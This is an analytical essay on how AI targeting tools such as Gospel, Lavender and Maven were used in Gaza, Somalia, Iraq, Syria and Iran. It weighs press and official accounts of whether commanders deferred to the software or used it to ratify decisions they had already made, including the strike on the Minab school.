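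Producing target packages faster can also leave more of the choice of target to the commander's preference. When a package takes days to build, the supply of packages limits what a commander can do. Suppose software produces 50 in a day for a unit that can carry out one raid. All 50 may look adequate on paper, so the evidence does little to narrow the choice, and the commander picks the target by preference. If the packages also arrive shortly before the helicopters have to leave, headquarters has as little time to object as it had in Anbar, even though nobody planned it.

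Lindsay noticed that impressive diagrams gave the analysts an "aura of professional expertise" in the eyes of the SEALs, even though the lines on them could be guesses. A computer's score might have more of this aura because it looks more neutral than the judgment of a colleague known to like raids. On Boswell's account, this would matter most when a strike is disputed and the people who must approve it treat technical evidence as decisive. But Lindsay's remark is one participant's impression of some wall charts, and only experiments can show whether people trust software more than a colleague who tells them the same thing.

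AI could also make the problem easier to detect. Much of what Lindsay describes is poor record-keeping, and a system that kept each target's name, sources and outcome together would let a headquarters calculate how often it caught the right person. The task force could have built a simple version in 2008 by adding one column to its mission spreadsheet. Lindsay suggests that drone strikes may be easier to oversee than raids, because they leave digital records that many officials can review. Officials could review the Aegis tapes from the Vincennes in the same way, but only after the ship had shot down the airliner.

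## What does the record from Gaza show?

Outsiders who study Israel's targeting software in Gaza have no equivalent of the ship's tapes that the Vincennes investigators had. They rely mainly on anonymous testimony, official statements, a lecture by an intelligence officer and some leaked documents. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The accounts do give a rough order of events, which can help us work out what commanders chose before the software recommended anyone as a target.

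### From data to a target

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems. They described the Gospel as a collection of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets the suggestions, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, a list of places ready to attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former army chief of staff, boasted that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

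According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on a scale from 1 to 100. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, until 2024, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that people in Gaza change phones all the time during a war, and may lose a phone or give it to a relative.

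A system called "Where's Daddy?" then tracks the phones of people the military has already marked as targets, and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that does this, but could not confirm other technical details. The military can use the alert to bomb the house while the target is inside.

Software also helped to estimate how many civilians were nearby. A soldier told The Washington Post that, in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the unit's analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were still in the district. They then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed green and the analysts could pass the building to a commander. The estimate could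 be too low if phones had run out of power. If 40 people live in a building and three quarters of the district's phones are dead, the formula would give an estimate of ten people in the building, when all 40 might be inside. With a limit of 20 civilian deaths, a strike that should be forbidden would then appear to be allowed.

The IDF describes the tools as more limited. It says the Gospel suggests structures that an analyst might look into, and Lavender is a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. IDF rules do not allow staff to identify a target from either tool alone. An analyst must independently examine the basis for the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

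In April 2024 the IDF denied using any AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist, in a full reply published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, which Abraham obtained on video. The officer described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, explained that the unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and said the unit had used the system in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that this may have been a different tool built on the same technology. In that case "Lavender" could be the name of the database alone, as the IDF maintains, but the denial about AI would still be wrong, at least for 2021. The IDF's current page, last updated in October 2026, makes the narrower claim that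 the tools do not select targets autonomously.

### The officers' account

Abraham's six officers all served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The Guardian's version, which Ednews reposted, relies on the same six people, so it does not corroborate their account. The officers said that for about two weeks the army treated Lavender as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found that about 90% of the people were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the army let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name, and the 20-second check became normal.

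Four of the six said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. That figure is not a count of people attacked, and the IDF denies that such a kill list existed.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, even if the staff did the check honestly. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, and one source complained that it was unclear how close to Hamas a person had to be to count. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when they drew the sample, and a lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes. If 90% of the 37,000 had been real members, Lavender would have found 33,300. But according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation, Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, so the numbers are not impossible, but it would have had to find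 most members of both groups. The error rate at the list's peak may well have been above 10%, and even 10% would be 3,700 people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

The officers also described limits on civilian deaths that depended on the target's rank. One put the limit for a junior militant at 15, and another put it at 20. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army authorised more than 100 on several occasions. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped to run the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero. In the November 2023 investigation, which drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, a source described a similar rule called "Collateral Damage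 5". When it was in force, units could strike every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths in its file.

The IDF replies that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike and do not permit strikes by category. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears. Suppose the limit for targets of a certain rank is 15 civilian deaths, and staff estimate that a strike on one such man's house will kill 12. They have assessed that house individually. But if they approve the strike because 12 is less than 15, nobody has asked whether killing this particular man is worth 12 civilian deaths, because whoever set the limit decided that in advance for everyone of his rank.

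The limits on endangering civilians are the best supported part of the testimony. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in The New York Times, reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, gave mid-ranking officers new authority, and that officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged to them that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack but said its methods remained lawful.

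The officers disagree about timing. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. But other sources said that approval to adopt Lavender's list came about two weeks into the war, and one said that the army moved everyone on the list into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, much of this bombing came before the army dropped the checks. Nobody has published a count of the strikes that began with a Lavender listing, so the system's share of the deaths is unknown.

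### Hasty operators or permissive commanders?

The Washington Post's sources described more varied checking than Abraham's did. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but at the outset of the war this fell to one. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said staff then "sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the predictions.

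*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of American cadets, cites this investigation in a footnote. It concludes that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. It also calls the controversy beyond the scope of the paper.

The Post's reporting supports them on the commanders but not on the operators. Analysts presumably did not cut the two-source rule on their own authority, and whoever did accepted more mistakes in return for more targets. As for the operators, another of the newspaper's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as Abraham's officers also described. The range of checking times, from three minutes to five hours, suggests that very short checks were not universal,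 but it cannot rule them out for some units in some weeks.

The two explanations are also compatible. Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error unless official procedures tell operators to follow an algorithm's recommendations uncritically. The officers Abraham interviewed said their procedure came close to this, because the army asked them to treat a listing as if it were an order. An officer following such a procedure spends 20 seconds on a name because a commander decided that was enough.

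### Evidence of deference

The 20-second check fits both deference and ratification, but another part of the testimony helps more to tell them apart. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war, so "we didn't know who the junior operatives were". Commanders could not already have chosen a man whom nobody had identified. If his name had not been on Lavender's list, the officer on duty would probably have had no reason to bomb his house. Lavender therefore probably had a large influence on which individuals died, and these approvals look more like deference than ratification.

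This inference has some weak points. The officer making the 20-second check may have been the last of several people to see the file, and an analyst may have spent hours on it earlier. Abraham's sources deny that this earlier review was required for junior targets, but the IDF says it always was. The analysts' work logs from October and November 2023 could settle this. Some names may also have come from older lists. The first several thousand people officers entered into the tracking systems included Hamas anti-tank operatives and special forces members, many of whom Israel may already have known about.

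At least one officer caught a serious mistake by reading the evidence. In an Associated Press investigation reprinted by Fortune (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described how the military's system had wrongly flagged high school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating item in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The officer stopped the error but worried about young colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly. The case also shows how little evidence a file might contain. An officer who checked only whether each student was male would have approved about half of a mixed class.

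Trust in the software may not be the main reason for the deference. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first, but that once the system seemed to be right most of the time, a shorter check became the protocol. From then on, they were following a rule as well as trusting the software. B. also gave a considered reason for relying on Lavender, saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a reasonable point about grieving soldiers, but the army could also have assigned a calmer analyst and allowed more time. Another officer defended the policy by arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the errors, a view that better training against automation bias would do little to change.

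### Evidence of choices made above

The sequence of events is the main reason to think the army used Lavender to carry out decisions that commanders had already made. The 7 October order loosened the rules within hours of the Hamas attack. The army also decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be killed at home, a status it had previously reserved for senior commanders. Abraham's sources said this policy made automation necessary, because staff could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand but not tens of thousands of junior members.

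Once the system was running, officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, according to B., an officer. B. said that the number of people marked "depends on where you set the bar", and that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to list police and civil defence workers. This is one officer's testimony, but it has some support from the November 2023 investigation, in which a source who had worked in the army's targeting division said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

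Commanders might lower a threshold because the evidence supports it. Staff might have tested people with lower scores and found that most of them were fighters too, or received new intelligence that made the scores more accurate. A dated record of such a test, made before the change, would seriously weaken the inference that commanders wanted more targets regardless of the evidence. None of the officers mentioned such a record, and B. said they lowered the threshold because they had run out of names.

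B. also said that the number of civilians officers were allowed to kill along with a junior militant fell from 15 to five during the first weeks. Attacks became "really difficult" because families were usually at home, and commanders then raised the limit again. If Lavender's list stayed roughly the same during those weeks, the changes in the limit explain why strikes on the people listed became harder and then easier. Records of daily strikes would show whether the number of attacks followed the limit or whether B. is remembering a few frustrating days.

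The choice of bomb had a similar effect, since two men with the same score could live or die depending on the height of their building. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones. One explained that a junior militant in a high-rise was therefore likely to survive, because killing him would have required a more precise bomb. A junior militant in a building with only a few floors was unlikely to survive.

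The pressure for more targets came from above, but a fairly junior officer worked out how to meet it. The officer told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer thought in retrospect that this had been a serious decision, and said that people at high levels did not make such decisions.

The policy of attacking every junior member of Hamas may also have depended on the software. The army needed a way to find them, and Israeli commanders had known since 2021 that their systems could produce targets far faster than analysts could. Some of the people The Washington Post spoke to argue that automation enabled the army to accept more civilian deaths. If so, Lavender influenced the decision to widen the campaign before it recommended anyone as a target in this war. Planning papers from before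 October 2023 might show whether commanders took this capacity into account.

The army's decision to bomb Gaza heavily seems to have owed little to software recommendations. The software probably had more effect on how long the army could keep up the pace, and most of all on which houses it hit. The army attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days of the 2023 campaign, and on 9 October its spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, and two people told The Washington Post that the Gospel refilled the target bank when it ran low. Without the software, the bombing would probably have slowed, or moved on to targets with less intelligence behind them.

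Some commanders may not have known that they were relying on AI. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that reports to the military's top leaders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference. A general who did not know that AI was involved could not have accepted a target too easily because he trusted computers, or used the AI's authority as cover.

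### Towers with one useful floor

The testimony comes closest to describing a target file as a pretext when it concerns residential towers, which the army called "power targets". A source who had taken part in earlier Israeli offensives told +972 Magazine that staff were asked to look for high-rises in which they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. The source saw the floor as "an excuse" to bring down the whole building and put pressure on civilians. A former intelligence official said Hamas was present everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a tower into a target could find a way.

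If that is true, finding a Hamas office in a tower does little to explain why the army chose it. If staff can link 95 of 100 towers to Hamas, requiring a link rules out only five, and the army must have some other reason for choosing which of the remaining 95 to bomb.

The sources described operations before October 2023 and did not say that the Gospel found the offices. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists power targets among the things the system identifies, but that does not show who first picked a given building. In October 2023 the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force was attacking whole neighbourhoods on a large scale and "not in a surgical manner". An investigator could test the claim that the floor was an excuse by checking whether staff requested intelligence on a tower before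 or after someone proposed destroying it, and whether a smaller weapon could have hit the office alone. One source said that more accurate weapons could have done this in 2021.

### Intelligence found after the choice

None of these accounts describes an officer citing a Lavender score or a Gospel suggestion to defend a strike that it had not caused. The IDF has mostly played down the systems in public, though it advertised the Gospel in November 2023, when a senior intelligence official credited it with great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants". This was closer to displaying competence, in Boswell's sense, than to justifying a particular strike. The direct evidence of intelligence being used to support a choice already made concerns other kinds of data.

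One source of justification for decisions already made is the archive of Palestinians' phone calls that Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud servers, where an officer said the army would "find the excuse" for arrests. The archive suits this purpose because it let officers listen to calls a person had made before they took an interest in that person. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, officers previously had to select people for surveillance before they could record their calls, whereas the new system normally kept everyone's calls for about a month.

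The evidence that the army also used the archive to defend killings is weaker than the evidence about arrests. In a passage about the West Bank, the Guardian wrote that "some in the unit claimed" the information had served to blackmail people, detain them, "or even justify their killing after the fact". +972 Magazine, which worked on the same investigation, wrote only that material from such surveillance "can be used" in these ways. The direct quotation is about arrests, and neither outlet describes a particular killing that the army defended with the archive. Human Rights Watch (2025) later wrote that Israeli authorities had "reportedly" used the data for these purposes, but did not mention that the allegation came from some members of the unit.

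The same investigation contains evidence that intelligence informed strikes. Unit 8200 sources said that officers used the archive to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza, and that when they planned to attack someone in a crowded area, they would examine calls made by people nearby. Officers can use an archive both to find targets and to justify decisions already made, and only the dates of the searches would show whether a given search came before or after the decision.

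Microsoft first said it had no information about what kind of data Unit 8200 was storing. The IDF said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements, and later that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft's own review then found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, according to Human Rights Watch. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that the company ended the military's access to the technology behind the archive in September 2025. Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data. This is good evidence that the archive existed, but it does not confirm the claims about excuses.

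The other case is a military intelligence unit whose job, according to its critics, was to supply justifications. *‘Legitimization Cell’* (+972 Magazine, August 2025) cites three intelligence sources who said the army set up the unit after 7 October 2023 to find material that would improve Israel's image abroad. One source said that when media criticism on an issue grew, the unit was told to find intelligence that could counter it. When the criticism was about the killing of journalists, the unit looked for a journalist it could link to Hamas. A source objected that finding one such person would not make it acceptable to kill the other 20.

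In this account, the desired conclusion came before the search for evidence, much as it did in Anbar. In the best documented case, two sources said that the unit misrepresented intelligence to portray a reporter as a Hamas platoon commander, and that its members were eager to label him a target. Someone realised that he really was a journalist, and the army did not attack him. Official security sources confirmed that military intelligence had set up research teams to expose journalists who, they said, belonged to Hamas. They described the work as reliable and said that the teams had no part in selecting individual targets. If that is true, the unit's files, like the phone archive, were not targeting recommendations, though a published accusation could still make a later strike easier to defend.

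The killing of the Al Jazeera reporter Anas Al-Sharif on 10 August 2025 is harder to classify. The army said it had targeted him and called him a Hamas terrorist posing as a journalist. The documents it released, which nobody has independently verified, showed him joining Hamas in 2013 and remaining active until an injury in 2017. Even if they are genuine, they do not show what he was doing in 2025. +972 Magazine argues that his case fits the unit's pattern, but quotes no source who says the unit worked on it. The army had publicly accused him in October 2024, ten months before the strike, so it did not invent the accusation afterwards, but it could have prepared it in advance as a pretext. To find out, an investigator would need to know when the army first considered killing him, and whether it began looking for the documents before or after that.

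## What does the US record with Maven show, from Somalia to Iran?

US forces began using AI to look for targets almost six years before the war in Gaza, through a Pentagon program called Project Maven. Outsiders know about the program mainly from officials' remarks, the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, and reconstructions of particular strikes. As in Gaza, outsiders rarely know what a commander would have done without the software.

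### Two systems called Maven

People use the name "Maven" for two kinds of software. The first is image recognition, which the Pentagon and its contractors trained on drone video and other imagery to pick out people, vehicles and other objects. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place.

The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes staff planning a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest targets, rank them and propose weapons, and it uses language models to summarise documents. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*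 that Palantir's software can automate the process so far that a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon.

The two kinds of software can fail in different ways. Image recognition might mistake a tractor for a tank in this morning's video. The Smart System might display a building based on an analyst's ten-year-old description, even though the building has since changed. That could happen even if no image recognition was involved.

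The published accuracy figures cover only image recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures may be out of date, and they do not measure how often a correctly identified lorry belonged to the enemy.

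Vice Admiral Whitworth, who used to run the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that Maven allowed 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Whitworth also said that a team of 20 using both kinds of software had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

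### The raid on al-Baghdadi

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, draws on Manson's book to describe Maven's part in the raid. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

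A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

Maven probably influenced this attack very strongly, because a commander cannot order an attack on a vehicle that nobody has noticed. It is also hard to see how the commander could have been ratifying an earlier choice. Someone might have spotted the vehicle a minute later without the software, but Manson's account gives no reason to assume so.

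It is less clear whether the commander deferred to Maven or made an informed decision. According to the published account, the software only reported that a vehicle was there, which was correct. If Barakat is right, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat. The account does not explain who made that judgment or what else they checked. The detection also did not affect the decision to raid the compound, since the raid was already under way.

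### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. By then, the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars had recorded in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

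| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

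The comparison is weak evidence that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI.

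A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that establishing AI's role from a large sample is "nigh impossible". The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The title is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it as a claim about the cause. The figures do not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians, or that it made them safer.

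The order of events resembles the one in Gaza, where commanders loosened the rules before the army relied heavily on Lavender. In Somalia, the looser rules and the new software may have increased each other's effect, because the software could find more possible targets and more of them would pass than under a near-certainty test.

The early software may also have been poor. According to Manson, the first models sometimes detected less than 10% of objects correctly in new terrain. This may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. When Airwars and The Intercept sent Palantir questions, a spokesperson defended Maven's technology in general terms, as critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did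 not explain the Somali figures.

### The 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

On 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes this as the first such public statement about individual US strikes.

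One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later acknowledged killing one civilian that night and sent the family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked about AI, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used" in targeting. The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

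Airwars points out that these statements seem contradictory. Both could be true if nobody recorded when staff used the software, but then the lack of any indication that they used it is very weak evidence that they didn't. The hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

The attack in Jordan prompted the decision to retaliate, so Maven probably influenced the choice of targets more than the decision to bomb. But if the military cannot tell whether the software proposed the car, it cannot know whether an officer would have struck the car without it. Whitworth said in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help an investigator only if staff kept it when they copied the intelligence into a strike file.

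### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Teachers had just started calling parents to pick up their children.

Outsiders can check part of what went wrong using satellite images and videos. The New York Times (2026) found that the school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. As of June 2026, the US had not formally admitted harming civilians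 there, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

The account of how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. They told The New York Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military to develop targets, had given CENTCOM outdated data that coded the building as military, and that CENTCOM officers used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. A source in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the area was a target, but did not know whether US forces had mistaken the school for the depot or hit it by accident.

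The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an American analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The planners in 2026 therefore seem to have had no easy way to find the analyst's warning.

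Senior commanders had also received a more general warning. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, Cohen cites sources who said commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, the commanders had received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". As reported, these messages were about the target list in general, and nothing suggests that anyone told the commanders it included a school.

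### What Maven reportedly recommended

There is strong evidence that Maven helped select targets in Iran, but most of it concerns the campaign as a whole. The Washington Post reported that, before the war, the system suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

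There is much less evidence about the school itself. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* repeats media reports that Maven copied the database's wrong classification and that nobody verified it. No official has said so on the record. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI as a possible cause, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who compile target lists and read satellite images.

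Later reports gave the software a larger role. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described the reported findings of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The summary under the headline is more cautious, listing outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites similar press reports and confirms that the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

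Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. It later defended Maven in a statement to Airwars and The Intercept, but only in general terms.

The accounts from March and September don't necessarily conflict. People probably made the original mistake by leaving the entry unchanged, and reliance on the software may help explain why nobody caught it before the strike. Outsiders cannot tell what "reliance" meant without the inquiry's text. The investigators might have found that officers trusted Maven's output too much, or only that the system let them prepare more targets than they could check.

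### The reviews before and after the strike

The military had several opportunities to catch the mistake. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers should update it with recent imagery. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could ask for image recognition software to compare old and new pictures. The comparison might have revealed the new entrances and the playground, so Maven's image recognition could have helped save the school. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

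It is also unclear whether CENTCOM ordered vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

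Within a week of the strike, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment. These checked whether the strike had hit the intended target, and indicated that the US was responsible for hitting the school. The DIA normally carries out the third stage, a fuller review of all the intelligence, but nobody had ordered it as of early July, according to Cohen. A US official said the independent inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace this review.

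Cohen's sources suspected another motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment had undermined Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. One source said that leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM did not want a repeat, which would mean they avoided an analysis because they feared the result. The inquiry went to CENTCOM in April, and the official said it was then delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

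### An old decision returned as a new recommendation

Once a building is in a target database, it may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike, a problem that Lavender's scores do not create. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialist analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, in databases on the Maven Smart System.

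This could have happened in Minab as follows. Before the fence went up, an analyst correctly recorded the building as part of a naval base. Years later, planners asked Maven for naval targets, and the system returned the building with coordinates and a priority. That result would repeat the analyst's old judgment and add no new evidence that the building was military, but to an officer looking at the screen it would seem to be a current finding from an advanced system.

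Suppose a target database holds 1,000 entries, of which 900 are still correct and 100 are outdated. A fresh check that rejected 90% of the outdated entries and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones would leave 810 correct entries and 10 outdated ones. Software that copied the database would keep all 1,000 entries, including the 100 outdated ones. An officer who compared the software's list with the database would find a perfect match, but the match would not show whether the entries were still correct.

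Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike hit the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis warned that if AI simply copies existing military tasks, it can "speed up that type of error".

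When an old entry comes back as a recommendation, accepting it is hard to classify as either deference or ratification. The commander in 2026 may never have heard of the building, so accepting the recommendation would be deference. For the military as a whole it would be closer to ratification, because its own analysts had chosen to list the building years before. That would be true even if those analysts never wanted the strike or had since left the job.

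If Cohen's sources are right, commanders relied on the database for targets but disregarded its warnings about the age of the intelligence, so too much trust in computers does not fully explain their decisions. They acted more like the raiding unit in Anbar, which tolerated data problems as long as they did not delay raids. The decision to go ahead despite the warnings also seems to have covered many targets at once, which would make it a standing rule about how old the evidence could be.

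### Had anyone already chosen the school?

The public record does not establish whether US forces would have hit the building without Maven's recommendation, and it is consistent with at least three answers.

Planners may have taken the building from an existing war plan, and Maven may only have displayed it. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defense official told The Washington Post, "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised." If so, Maven may have had almost no influence on the choice of building, although the old target-list entry would have had a great deal.

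The building may instead have been a late addition. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and another of the newspaper's sources did not know whether the school was among them. If Maven drew attention to a building that nobody had planned to strike, its recommendation could have been decisive.

The building may also have been on a list already, and Maven's speed or ranking may have moved it into the first day's strikes. For example, if staff working without the software could have prepared only 300 of the first 1,000 targets, and the school was number 700, it would have been hit later, if at all. Even a day's delay would probably have saved the children, since the school was sending them home when the missiles hit. But Iran's navy was a top priority, so a building listed as part of a naval base might have been among the first targets anyway.

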